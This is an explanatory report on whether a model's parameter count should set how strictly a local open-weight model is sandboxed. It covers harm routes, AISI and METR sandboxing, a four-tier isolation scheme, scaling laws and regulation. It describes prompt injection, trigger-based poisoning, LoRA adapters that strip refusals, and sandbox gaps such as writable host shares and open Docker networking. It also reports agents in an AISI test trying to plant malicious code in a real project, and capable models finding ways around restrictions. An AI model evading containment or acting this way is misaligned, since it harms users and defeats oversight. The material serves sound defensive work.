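# Parameter count as a guide to the risk of running an AI model locally, and the other factors that should set the testing tier

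## How a local model can cause harm, and what a testing tier sets

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Its name usually includes the parameter count, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Sizes range from under one billion to more than a trillion. Before running a model for the first time, the user has to decide how strictly to isolate it from the rest of the computer and from the internet. Many people base this decision on parameter count, running a 3B model directly on a laptop but putting a 100B model on a locked-down machine. Judging that rule requires knowing how a file of numbers could do damage.

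### From file to text to action

The downloaded file holds the parameters and a description of how they fit together. An inference engine, a program such as llama.cpp or vLLM, loads the file into memory. When the user types a prompt, the engine splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers and passes those through the model's layers, which produce a probability for every token that could come next. The engine picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, the browser project's rules for its own developers, similarly describe a model as layers of mathematical operations. The result is text on a screen, and the calculation itself does not open documents or contact servers.

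The text has an effect only if another program acts on it. That program is the harness, the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, along with a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the harness runs the command and pastes the result into the next prompt. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the harness determines how much of the surrounding system an agent can touch. The same 7B file can be connected to a chat window or to a shell with access to all of its owner's documents.

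A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them, so a model with 100 billion parameters might use only 10 billion, called its active parameters, for any given token. It needs memory for all 100 billion but only about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 10B model. File size is a poor guide to parameter count because quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. A 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

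Models with the same parameter count can also differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, and may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains a model further to follow requests and use tools, while safety tuning trains it to refuse harmful requests. Developers often publish a base model and an instruction-tuned version at the same size.

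### Four routes to harm

The most direct way a local model can cause harm is through hostile code in the model file or the engine that reads it. Parameters can't run on their own, but some file formats can also hold executable code, and the engine can have bugs like any other software. Chromium's guidelines note that developers in practice implement models in memory-unsafe languages, in which malformed input can corrupt a program's memory and sometimes give an attacker control of it. The same guidelines treat a model as no riskier than the rest of Chrome's code once its provenance is verified (who made it, who has altered it since, and whether the file is the one they published). Parameter count has no bearing on this risk, because a malicious file needs only a few lines of code, which fit in even the smallest model's file and can run before anyone types a prompt. The provenance checks below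 cover malicious files.

A model can also cause harm through tools, when the harness runs a command from the model that deletes the wrong folder or sends a password to a stranger. In its August 2025 post *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern in tests of agents. An outsider may also steer the model through prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that the model obeys as if its user had written it. The Chromium project tells its developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

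What the harness can reach limits this damage, and the limit is the same for a 3B model as for a 300B one. Within that limit, the risk depends on the model's capability. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer errors but are better at finding a way around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down. So low capability doesn't make a small model with write access to a home directory any safer, and if anything its errors are the hazard.

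Training can also make a model harmful. A developer may have left bad behaviour in by accident, or somebody may have planted it by poisoning, which means slipping documents into the training data so that the model misbehaves when it meets a trigger. A poisoned model might write sound code for months but insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A malware scanner will not detect this, because the behaviour is in the model's parameters and the file contains no hostile code. Later changes to a model can add to the problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how people fine-tune, merge and quantize open-weight models, remove their safeguards and re-upload them, and warns that a safety evaluation of the original does not apply to these derivatives. In principle, a model of any size can be poisoned, because small models can also learn to link a trigger to a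 response. Whether large models are easier or harder to poison has to be determined by experiment.

The remaining route to harm is misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model's knowledge or abilities for bad ends, such as making working malware or a weapon. Size is most relevant here because the model's ability limits the harm and larger models are generally more able, but size is still only a proxy for ability. Isolation does little to prevent misuse. A sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted code) can stop a command from leaving the machine, but it cannot stop a person from copying out an answer. The company behind a hosted model can watch for abuse and cut a user off, but *MAIAM* points out that a developer cannot do this after an unrestricted open-weight release. Misuse is a small concern for someone testing a model alone for private use, and a larger one for someone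 about to open it to a few hundred colleagues.

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents slightly differently, into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. Its engineers were writing about the company's own models, so they had no reason to suspect the model file. Their "misbehavior" also covers both tools and training, which this report treats as separate routes because they need different remedies. A tighter harness limits what any bad command can do, but even the tightest harness doesn't stop planted behaviour that reaches the user as plausible text.

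A cutoff by parameter count can therefore say something about misuse and, more loosely, about tools. Against a hostile file it is useless.

### AISI's three axes

AISI's toolkit is a set of add-ons to Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. Its accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model gets and whether it may execute code. Host covers how well the setup keeps the model from escaping into, or compromising, the host machine. Network covers which outside systems the model can contact. The levels on these axes combine into a short code. For example, *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses "T0.H2.N2" for its own case, a single operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure they trust.

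The axes are worth setting separately, because a setup can be strict on one and loose on another. A strong host boundary does not close a connection that the tester has left open. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

The main choice on the host axis is between containers and virtual machines. A container isolates a program's files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and whoever takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products: one built on ordinary containers, three on microVMs (stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly) and one on gVisor, which puts a substitute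 kernel between the program and the real one. Programs in the container product ran on the host's kernel, so many published kernel flaws would work there as they would outside. Its engine also had the most recorded escape bugs in the period they examined, with four compared to two for the microVM engine Firecracker and none for gVisor.

A virtual machine does not guarantee safety by itself, though. Two of the three microVM products shipped with engine versions that were more than a year out of date and lacked a fix for a known serious flaw. The third had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public testing of its engine either, and they class its risk as unmeasured. For an individual, keeping the software patched may matter as much as picking the right category.

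AISI also chose to keep the model separate from the place where its tool calls run. Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. *Isolation Levels*, documentation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the same arrangement, in which the program that calls the model stays outside and the sandbox holds only the agent's commands. If a command wrecks the sandbox, the sandbox can be discarded. AISI still foresees attacks from inside the sandbox, in which an agent sends back data crafted to break into Inspect's own code.

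The separation also has gaps that are easy to miss. AISI's technical documentation, *Sandboxing*, warns that only work a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there, while the tool's own code runs outside with whatever network access the main program has. A web-search tool therefore keeps working when the container is offline. Inspect's standard Docker container has no network access, but a custom configuration replaces all of the standard settings, including that one. Docker allows outbound connections by default, so a tester who forgets to include the line that disables networking gives the agent internet access.

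The engine that runs a downloaded model needs its own sandbox, in addition to the one for tool calls. Evaluators often call a model on its developer's servers, where a malicious model file would put the developer's machines at risk. A local user has both the file and the engine on their own machine, outside the tool-call sandbox. RamaLama, an open-source program for running local models, sandboxes the engine by default, as Red Hat described in February 2025. It starts llama.cpp or vLLM in a container without administrator rights, makes the model file read-only, cuts off the network and deletes anything written during the session. This is a good arrangement, but the container still shares the host's kernel. Stronger isolation is hard to combine with the graphics processor (GPU) that most people want for a large model. None of the hardened runtimes on METR's platform can pass a GPU through,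 so anything there that needs one runs in an ordinary container.

### The four tiers

A testing tier is a fixed set of limits on a model's tools, host access and network access. The scale below is original to this reference and adds a column for oversight to AISI's three axes. At every tier, the engine itself has no outbound network access and has read-only access to the model file.

| Tier | Tooling | Host | Network | Oversight |
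|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; text only | Engine in a container | None | The user alone |
| 2 | Tools, but no credentials or real data | Tool calls in a container | None | The user alone |
| 3 | Tools the task needs | Tool calls in a virtual machine | Named domains only | Live monitoring |
| 4 | Tools the test needs | A separate physical machine | No route to other systems | Monitoring, and a second person's sign-off |

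Tier 1 lets the model do the least, and Tier 4 has the strongest containment. Testers move a model to a higher tier because they want it to do more or because they trust it less, so the tiers do not simply run from loose to strict.

Tier 1 removes the tool route. If the file is malicious, its code runs in a container with no network and has to break out before it can steal anything. Tier 1 does not protect against a planted flaw in code that the user copies out and runs elsewhere.

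Exceptions to a Tier 2 container's isolation can weaken its protection. AISI warns in its documentation that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container, and that a writable folder shared with the host lets an agent change files outside the sandbox, possibly including the configuration that confines it. Inspect blocks such shares by default, but anyone setting up Tier 2 by hand has to block them manually.

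Tier 3 is close to what some organisations already recommend for everyday coding agents. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends that staff run them in microVMs, with every domain blocked until someone allows it. An allowlist is a weaker limit than it looks, because allowing a domain allows everything a program can do through it, including uploads. Anthropic's engineers came to regard theirs as a grant of capabilities for this reason. Tier 3 therefore includes live monitoring, which means that a person or an automatic check follows the run and can stop it. Asking the user to approve each action is a poor substitute, because users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw.

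Tier 4 avoids the GPU problem by using a machine that has only the engine, the tools and the graphics card on it. *Guillotine* (2025), a design that uses six levels of isolation to contain hostile AI systems, has a more elaborate version of Tier 4's sign-off. Five of its seven administrators must agree to loosen the isolation level, but only three to tighten it. Tier 4 borrows this asymmetry by requiring two people to agree before the run starts or any limit is removed, while letting either of them end the run.

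About six in ten of the harnesses surveyed in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) would not meet the host requirement of Tier 2, because 17% ran commands directly on the host and 45% only started them as separate processes. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for Macs, reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, but its evidence is anecdotal.

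## What parameter count tells you about a model

Parameter count is the easiest fact to get about a model before running it. Users can look it up for free, and after downloading the model file, they can check the count without trusting anyone. The file lists the dimensions of every block of parameters, because the engine needs them to load the model. Multiplying the dimensions of each block and adding the results gives the total.

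Other information about a model is harder to find than its parameter count. Developers often don't disclose their training data, and the benchmark scores in a model's description are usually the developer's own. Testing a model's ability means running it, and the testing tier has to be set before then. Parameter count would therefore be a convenient guide if it predicted risk. The idea has some theoretical support, because extra parameters help a model predict text and give it room to store facts.

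### The scaling law

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. The best-known formula for this is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a model that DeepMind built in 2022. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives it in this form:

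L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

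*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the law to the 245 original data points and got E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. With those constants, a 7B model trained on a trillion tokens has a size penalty of about 0.182 and a data penalty of 0.084, for a loss of 2.083. A 70B model trained on the same data has the same data penalty, but its size penalty drops to 0.082 and its loss to 1.983. With data held fixed, a larger model always has a lower loss because the size penalty shrinks as N grows. Even with unlimited data, the 7B model's loss would level off at 1.999, still above the 70B model's loss on a trillion tokens.

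But two models on a download page have rarely been trained on the same amount of data. If the 70B model had been trained on only 100 billion tokens, its loss would be 2.095, higher than the 2.035 expected of a 7B model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

These constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the original fit, found nearly the same exponent for size (0.348, against 0.339 originally) but a clearly different one for data (0.366, against 0.285). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the formula fits the original data relatively poorly and recommends more flexible methods.

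The relative importance of size and data also depends on what the model is learning. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 data points from models trained on code. For a 3B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the code fit gives a data penalty about three times as large as the size penalty. In the general-text fit above, the size penalty for such a model is slightly larger than the data penalty. Parameter count is therefore a less complete guide to coding ability, which matters a great deal once a model has a shell, than to performance on ordinary text. Loss is also an average over many tokens, and a drop of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular skill.

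### How much a model can store

Parameter count puts a more concrete limit on how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people and trained models of many sizes on them. They used the accuracy of each model's answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model shapes and datasets, when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

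In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They increased the amount of data until the models could memorize no more, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. At 4 bits, a little above the higher estimate, it could store 3.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A model's capacity is still very small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth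 of its training data.

A model's measured capacity per parameter depends on how researchers measure it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own experiments with random data, which would give a 7B model a capacity of 0.7 gigabytes. However, capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count in all of these experiments.

Real models may store much less than the maximum. When facts appeared only 100 times in training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were also junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Two 7B models can therefore differ a lot in the knowledge they store. The limit applies to the total, so even a very small model has room for a planted trigger or a page of dangerous instructions, which takes up only a few kilobytes.

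### Recall of obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) measured how closely stored knowledge follows size in open-weight models of known size. (Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, is not the Li of the storage experiments.) He did this so that he could estimate the unpublished sizes of closed models from the number of obscure facts they can recall. The open-weight measurements are the useful part for someone choosing a testing tier.

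The test, first released in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easiest ask for facts like the capital of Portugal. Many of the hardest ask when a little-known institution opened, or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Li chose facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out by reasoning. He set the levels using six reference models of increasing strength. Each question belongs to the level of the weakest reference model that answered it correctly, and the seventh level holds the questions that none could answer.

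Li put the questions to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. He fitted a straight line relating each model's score to the logarithm of its parameter count. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. On this line, a 3B model scores about 32% and a 100B model about 56%.

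Li also ran the calculation in reverse, leaving out each model in turn and estimating its size from its score. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The 90% prediction interval reaches about threefold in either direction. Some misses were much larger. Nemotron-70B scored like a model of about 490B, while Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scored like one of 18B. Li suspects that Scout's training made it decline many questions. A refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer on this test, so a model that refuses often looks smaller than it is. Li also left some models out of the 93 because they refused too often or later training had degraded them, so the fit would probably be looser for a model picked at random.

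A 7B model from 2026 recalls about as many obscure facts as one from 2023. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall scores at a fixed parameter count rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning, however. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed parameter count.

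The first version of the study had serious faults. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and described the results in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The study's scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, so a weak model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a level. The code raised those negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Removing the zero floor lowered the R² from 0.917 to 0.815, and fixing both problems lowered the size estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

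Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. His revised version, which the figures above come from, drops 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The estimates for closed models are still unreliable, but someone who has the model file doesn't need them. The link between size and recall in open-weight models held in every test Benjamin and Lawrence tried, as did the lack of improvement over time. They put the R² between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the scoring.

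The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also found that factual accuracy rises with size among open-weight models, but larger models were not consistently less likely to make up an answer when they lacked the correct one.

### Knowledge of computer security

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) measured knowledge closer to what might worry a user than founding years are. The researchers collected 437 multiple-choice questions from practice material for professional certifications in Cisco networking, Fortinet's security products and industrial control system security. Among open-weight models, average accuracy rose clearly with parameter count, and the largest models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, scored near the top.

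Models of similar size still differed widely. Llama 2 70B did much worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B came close to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 29 and 17 times as many parameters, respectively. Keppler and colleagues credit better training methods, especially more careful data selection. General security knowledge is also probably easier to fit into a small model than Li's obscure facts, because it is common on the web and partly a matter of reasoning.

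The scores may be this close partly because some questions are easy. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of the test by removing every question that at least two of three small models (3B to 4B) had answered correctly, which cut about half of the certification questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 25 percentage points lower on this version, while the best models lost little. The averages on the full test therefore understate large models' advantage.

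Model size made almost no difference to scores on the hardest questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing industrial systems. Even the largest models got fewer than 40% of them right. Keppler and colleagues think that the web contains relatively little text on such standards, and extra parameters can't store what wasn't in the training data. A multiple-choice test also shows only whether a model can recognise the right answer, so finding out whether it can break into a system requires tests of hacking ability.

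### The smallest models

The smallest models do seem to be too small for some tasks. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters to learn whether malware could one day carry its own language model. They asked the models to write two kinds of short program that an intruder might use after breaking into a computer. The models had to write them in Python and in Lua, a less common language.

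In the basic test, no model below 300 million parameters produced a working program. The models with 360 million and 500 million parameters sometimes completed the easier task in Python. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model was reliable, and only when the request specified the task well. The smaller models often did worse with this fuller request.

This floor is too low to support the usual rule. Someone who treats a 3B model as harmless is assuming it can't write working code, but a model half that size could, at least for short programs. Hortea and colleagues used the models as downloaded, and further training on a narrow task might get working code out of a smaller one. But their 1.5B model came from a family built for coding, and a general-purpose model of that size might do worse.

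### Which parameter count to use

Some developers put both the total and the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model in its name, as in "30B-A3B". Whether this model falls under a 10B size cutoff depends on which count is used.

Total parameter count is a better guide to a model's stored knowledge than active parameter count. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters predicted scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. This would be expected if facts are spread across all the experts, including those not used for a given token. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their storage capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models with the same total.

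Benjamin and Lawrence argue that the gap in R² exaggerates the difference, because most of the active counts fall between about 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers R² even for a good predictor. They instead compare the typical error when estimating a model's size, which in the first version of the study was a factor of 1.69 using active parameters and 1.49 using the total. They still favour the total, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, performed like a dense model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion.

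All of this concerns knowledge. Active parameters may matter more for reasoning or coding, which Li deliberately kept out of the questions. The total parameter count is the more cautious guide, since it is always the larger number.

Quantization leaves the parameter count unchanged but can reduce how much knowledge the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantizing their models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce their storage capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At those rates, a 7B model at 4 bits would store about 4.9 billion bits of knowledge, less than the 6 billion a 3B model would store at 8 bits. They tested only one quantization method, on models they had filled close to capacity, so a typical downloaded model may lose less.

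Parameter count can be misleading when someone has modified a model with an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how the model behaves. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a pair of thin matrices for each large matrix it modifies. The engine multiplies the two thin matrices together and adds the result to the original. For an original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million parameters, a typical pair might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. That pair has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the original, but it may be enough to remove a model's refusals or add a new behavior. If someone merges the adapter into the model before uploading it, the result has exactly as many parameters as the original, so you can't use parameter count to tell the developer's version from one that a stranger has altered.

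### How far size can guide the choice of tier

Parameter count is a good guide to how many obscure facts a model has stored, and a model with fewer than about 300 million parameters probably can't write a useful program unaided. Even the limit on facts applies only when the model can't look things up. Li notes that a model with access to outside documents could score well on his test without having stored the answers, and a 3B model with a web-search tool has such access.

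None of these studies tested a model doing tasks on a real user's machine. Li asked short factual questions, Keppler and colleagues used multiple choice, and Hortea and colleagues asked for two kinds of program. They did not measure how often models of different sizes delete the wrong folder, follow instructions hidden in a web page or respond to a planted trigger. A testing tier has to contain these failures, so a low parameter count alone is not a reason to relax its limits.

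## Why a fixed size cutoff goes out of date

Someone who sets a cutoff at 70 billion parameters expects the models above it to be more capable than those below it. This usually holds among models that one developer released at about the same time. In tests of how well models work out what other people believe, *CogToM* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-7B and that Llama-2-13B beat Llama-2-7B. But Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, which are older and larger. A cutoff at 10 billion parameters would have put Qwen2.5-7B on the safe side, even though it scored highest of those three.

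### How capability density is measured

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models are gaining on large ones. They defined a model's capability density as the size a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual size:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

A model's density is N̂(S)/N, where N is its parameter count, S is its benchmark score, and N̂(S) is the size of the reference model that would get the same score. A 4B model that performs like a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

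Nobody has trained a reference model at every possible size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated N̂ in steps. They trained six models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the results to a version of the scaling law described above, L = aN^−α + bD^−β, where L is the loss on benchmark answers. Models that small mostly guess at random on benchmarks, so Xiao and colleagues used stronger models to relate loss to score, with an S-shaped curve that is flat near random guessing and near the maximum score. To find a model's density, they convert its score to a loss and solve for N̂, the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

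The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so density counts the benefit of training on much more data as if it came from extra parameters. Developers can therefore raise density just by training for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase they found to more and cleaner data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

They calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Llama 1, from February 2023, came out below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. A line through the densest models at each date has this form:

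ln(ρ_max) = At + B

With t in days, A is about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubles about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The study reports a doubling time of 3.3 months, which matches A rounded to 0.007. Tsinghua University's news page *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* covers the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for 51 models released up to April 2025.

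The same research group develops the MiniCPM models and trained its reference models on MiniCPM's data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other reference models or benchmarks would give a somewhat different rate. They also found that compressing a large model into a smaller one usually doesn't raise density. Of the compressed models they checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from.

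### What the trend does to a cutoff

If the maximum density doubles every 3.5 months, the smallest model with a given ability has half as many parameters after each doubling. Matching the best 70B model from when the cutoff was set would then take 70 × 2^(−t/3.5) billion parameters after t months, or about 6.5 billion after a year. With a doubling time of 3.3 months, it would take about 5.6 billion. The right-hand column below assumes progress is half as fast.

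| Time since the cutoff was set | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70B | 70B |
| 6 months | 21B | 39B |
| 1 year | 6.5B | 21B |
| 2 years | 0.6B | 6.5B |

These figures describe the densest models, and a typical downloaded model will be further behind. The densest models are the relevant ones because a cutoff has to work for the best model someone might run under it. The trend can't continue indefinitely. After three years, the formula gives 56 million parameters, but in the tests by Hortea and colleagues, no model below 300 million parameters could write a working program.

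In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) found a similar rate with a simpler method. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year, equivalent to halving every 3.6 months.

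The two studies share some benchmarks and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. A 35% average is also a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The paper is from January 2026, but the leaderboard closed in March 2025, so Puri's "past year" probably ended around then.

### Where small models have not caught up

One objection is that developers tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the scores overstate what the models can do. Puri accepts that this happens, as do Xiao and colleagues. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows that a single score can mislead. Hunyuan-4B, which Tencent released in August 2025, scores 61% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in October 2024, scores 60%. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test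 that relies more on knowledge, the 4B model scores 52% and Claude scores 77%. Some of these scores come from the developers, and the gap on MMLU-Pro could reflect either tuning or the 4B model's lack of room for facts. Either way, the similar scores on GPQA Diamond don't show that the two models are equally capable.

If half of the apparent progress came from tuning, the right-hand column of the table would apply, and the 70B cutoff would take two years instead of one to fall to 6.5B.

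A more serious objection is that the shrinkage depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used leaderboard results and their own tests of newer models to estimate the score that the top 2% of models of a given size reach. Between the start and end of their data, this score for a 13B model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest questions in a competition mathematics set, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. For recall of obscure facts, Li found no significant improvement at a fixed size, although the densing law would have predicted a gain of about 1.3 percentage points a month.

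So a size cutoff goes out of date slowly if it is meant to limit what a model knows, which could matter for misuse when the model can't search the web. A cutoff meant to limit how well a model reasons goes out of date quickly, and an agent with a shell depends mostly on reasoning.

### What fits on one gaming card

The memory of a home user's graphics card already limits the size of the models they can run. Epoch AI used this limit to estimate how far behind the frontier a home user is. It calculated that, with parameters stored at 4 bits, Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, up to about 40 billion. It then compared the best open-weight models within those limits with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025.

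The home user was 6 to 12 months behind. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index of several benchmarks, about 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer from two models. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest, because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

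Every model in that comparison would count as small under a 70B or 100B cutoff. A user applying such a cutoff in August 2025 would have given the least strict treatment to models that scored about as well on these tests as the best models had a year or less earlier.

Epoch AI's more recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, including many too large for any gaming card. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. The four-month figure counts an open model as caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all of their strongest models. For hacking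 and other computer security skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

### Size numbers in law

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also used parameter count to pick out models that need attention. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was broadly applicable, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. But the order based its reporting duties on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

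Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality. A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties by itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission instead used training compute as its main indication that a model is general-purpose, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations).

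The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Annex XIII of the Act lists parameter count as one of several criteria for identifying models with systemic risk. The others include the quality and size of the training data, training compute, capabilities and the number of users. The Commission can change the thresholds as technology improves, so a developer should check the current text before relying on them.

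California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. None of these laws was written for someone deciding how to isolate a model at home. A billion-parameter threshold would cover almost every model that person might download, while the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds would cover hardly any.

### Why lawmakers prefer compute

Developers and regulators usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

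C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

Training a 7B model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 70B model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23. The larger model has ten times as many parameters but took a third more compute to train. Both are above the EU's 10^23 threshold and far below its 10^25 threshold. To reach 10^25, the 7B model would need about 238 trillion tokens.

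Unlike parameter count, compute therefore reflects how long the developer trained the model. This may be why compute thresholds seem to go out of date more slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models reached with a given amount of training compute in successive periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the estimate from one period remained accurate in the next. Mathematics was the main exception. When they tested about 2,400 other models, some released as late as March 2026, the earlier estimates mostly held again. Much of the apparent shrinkage in the densing law may come from developers using more compute per parameter.

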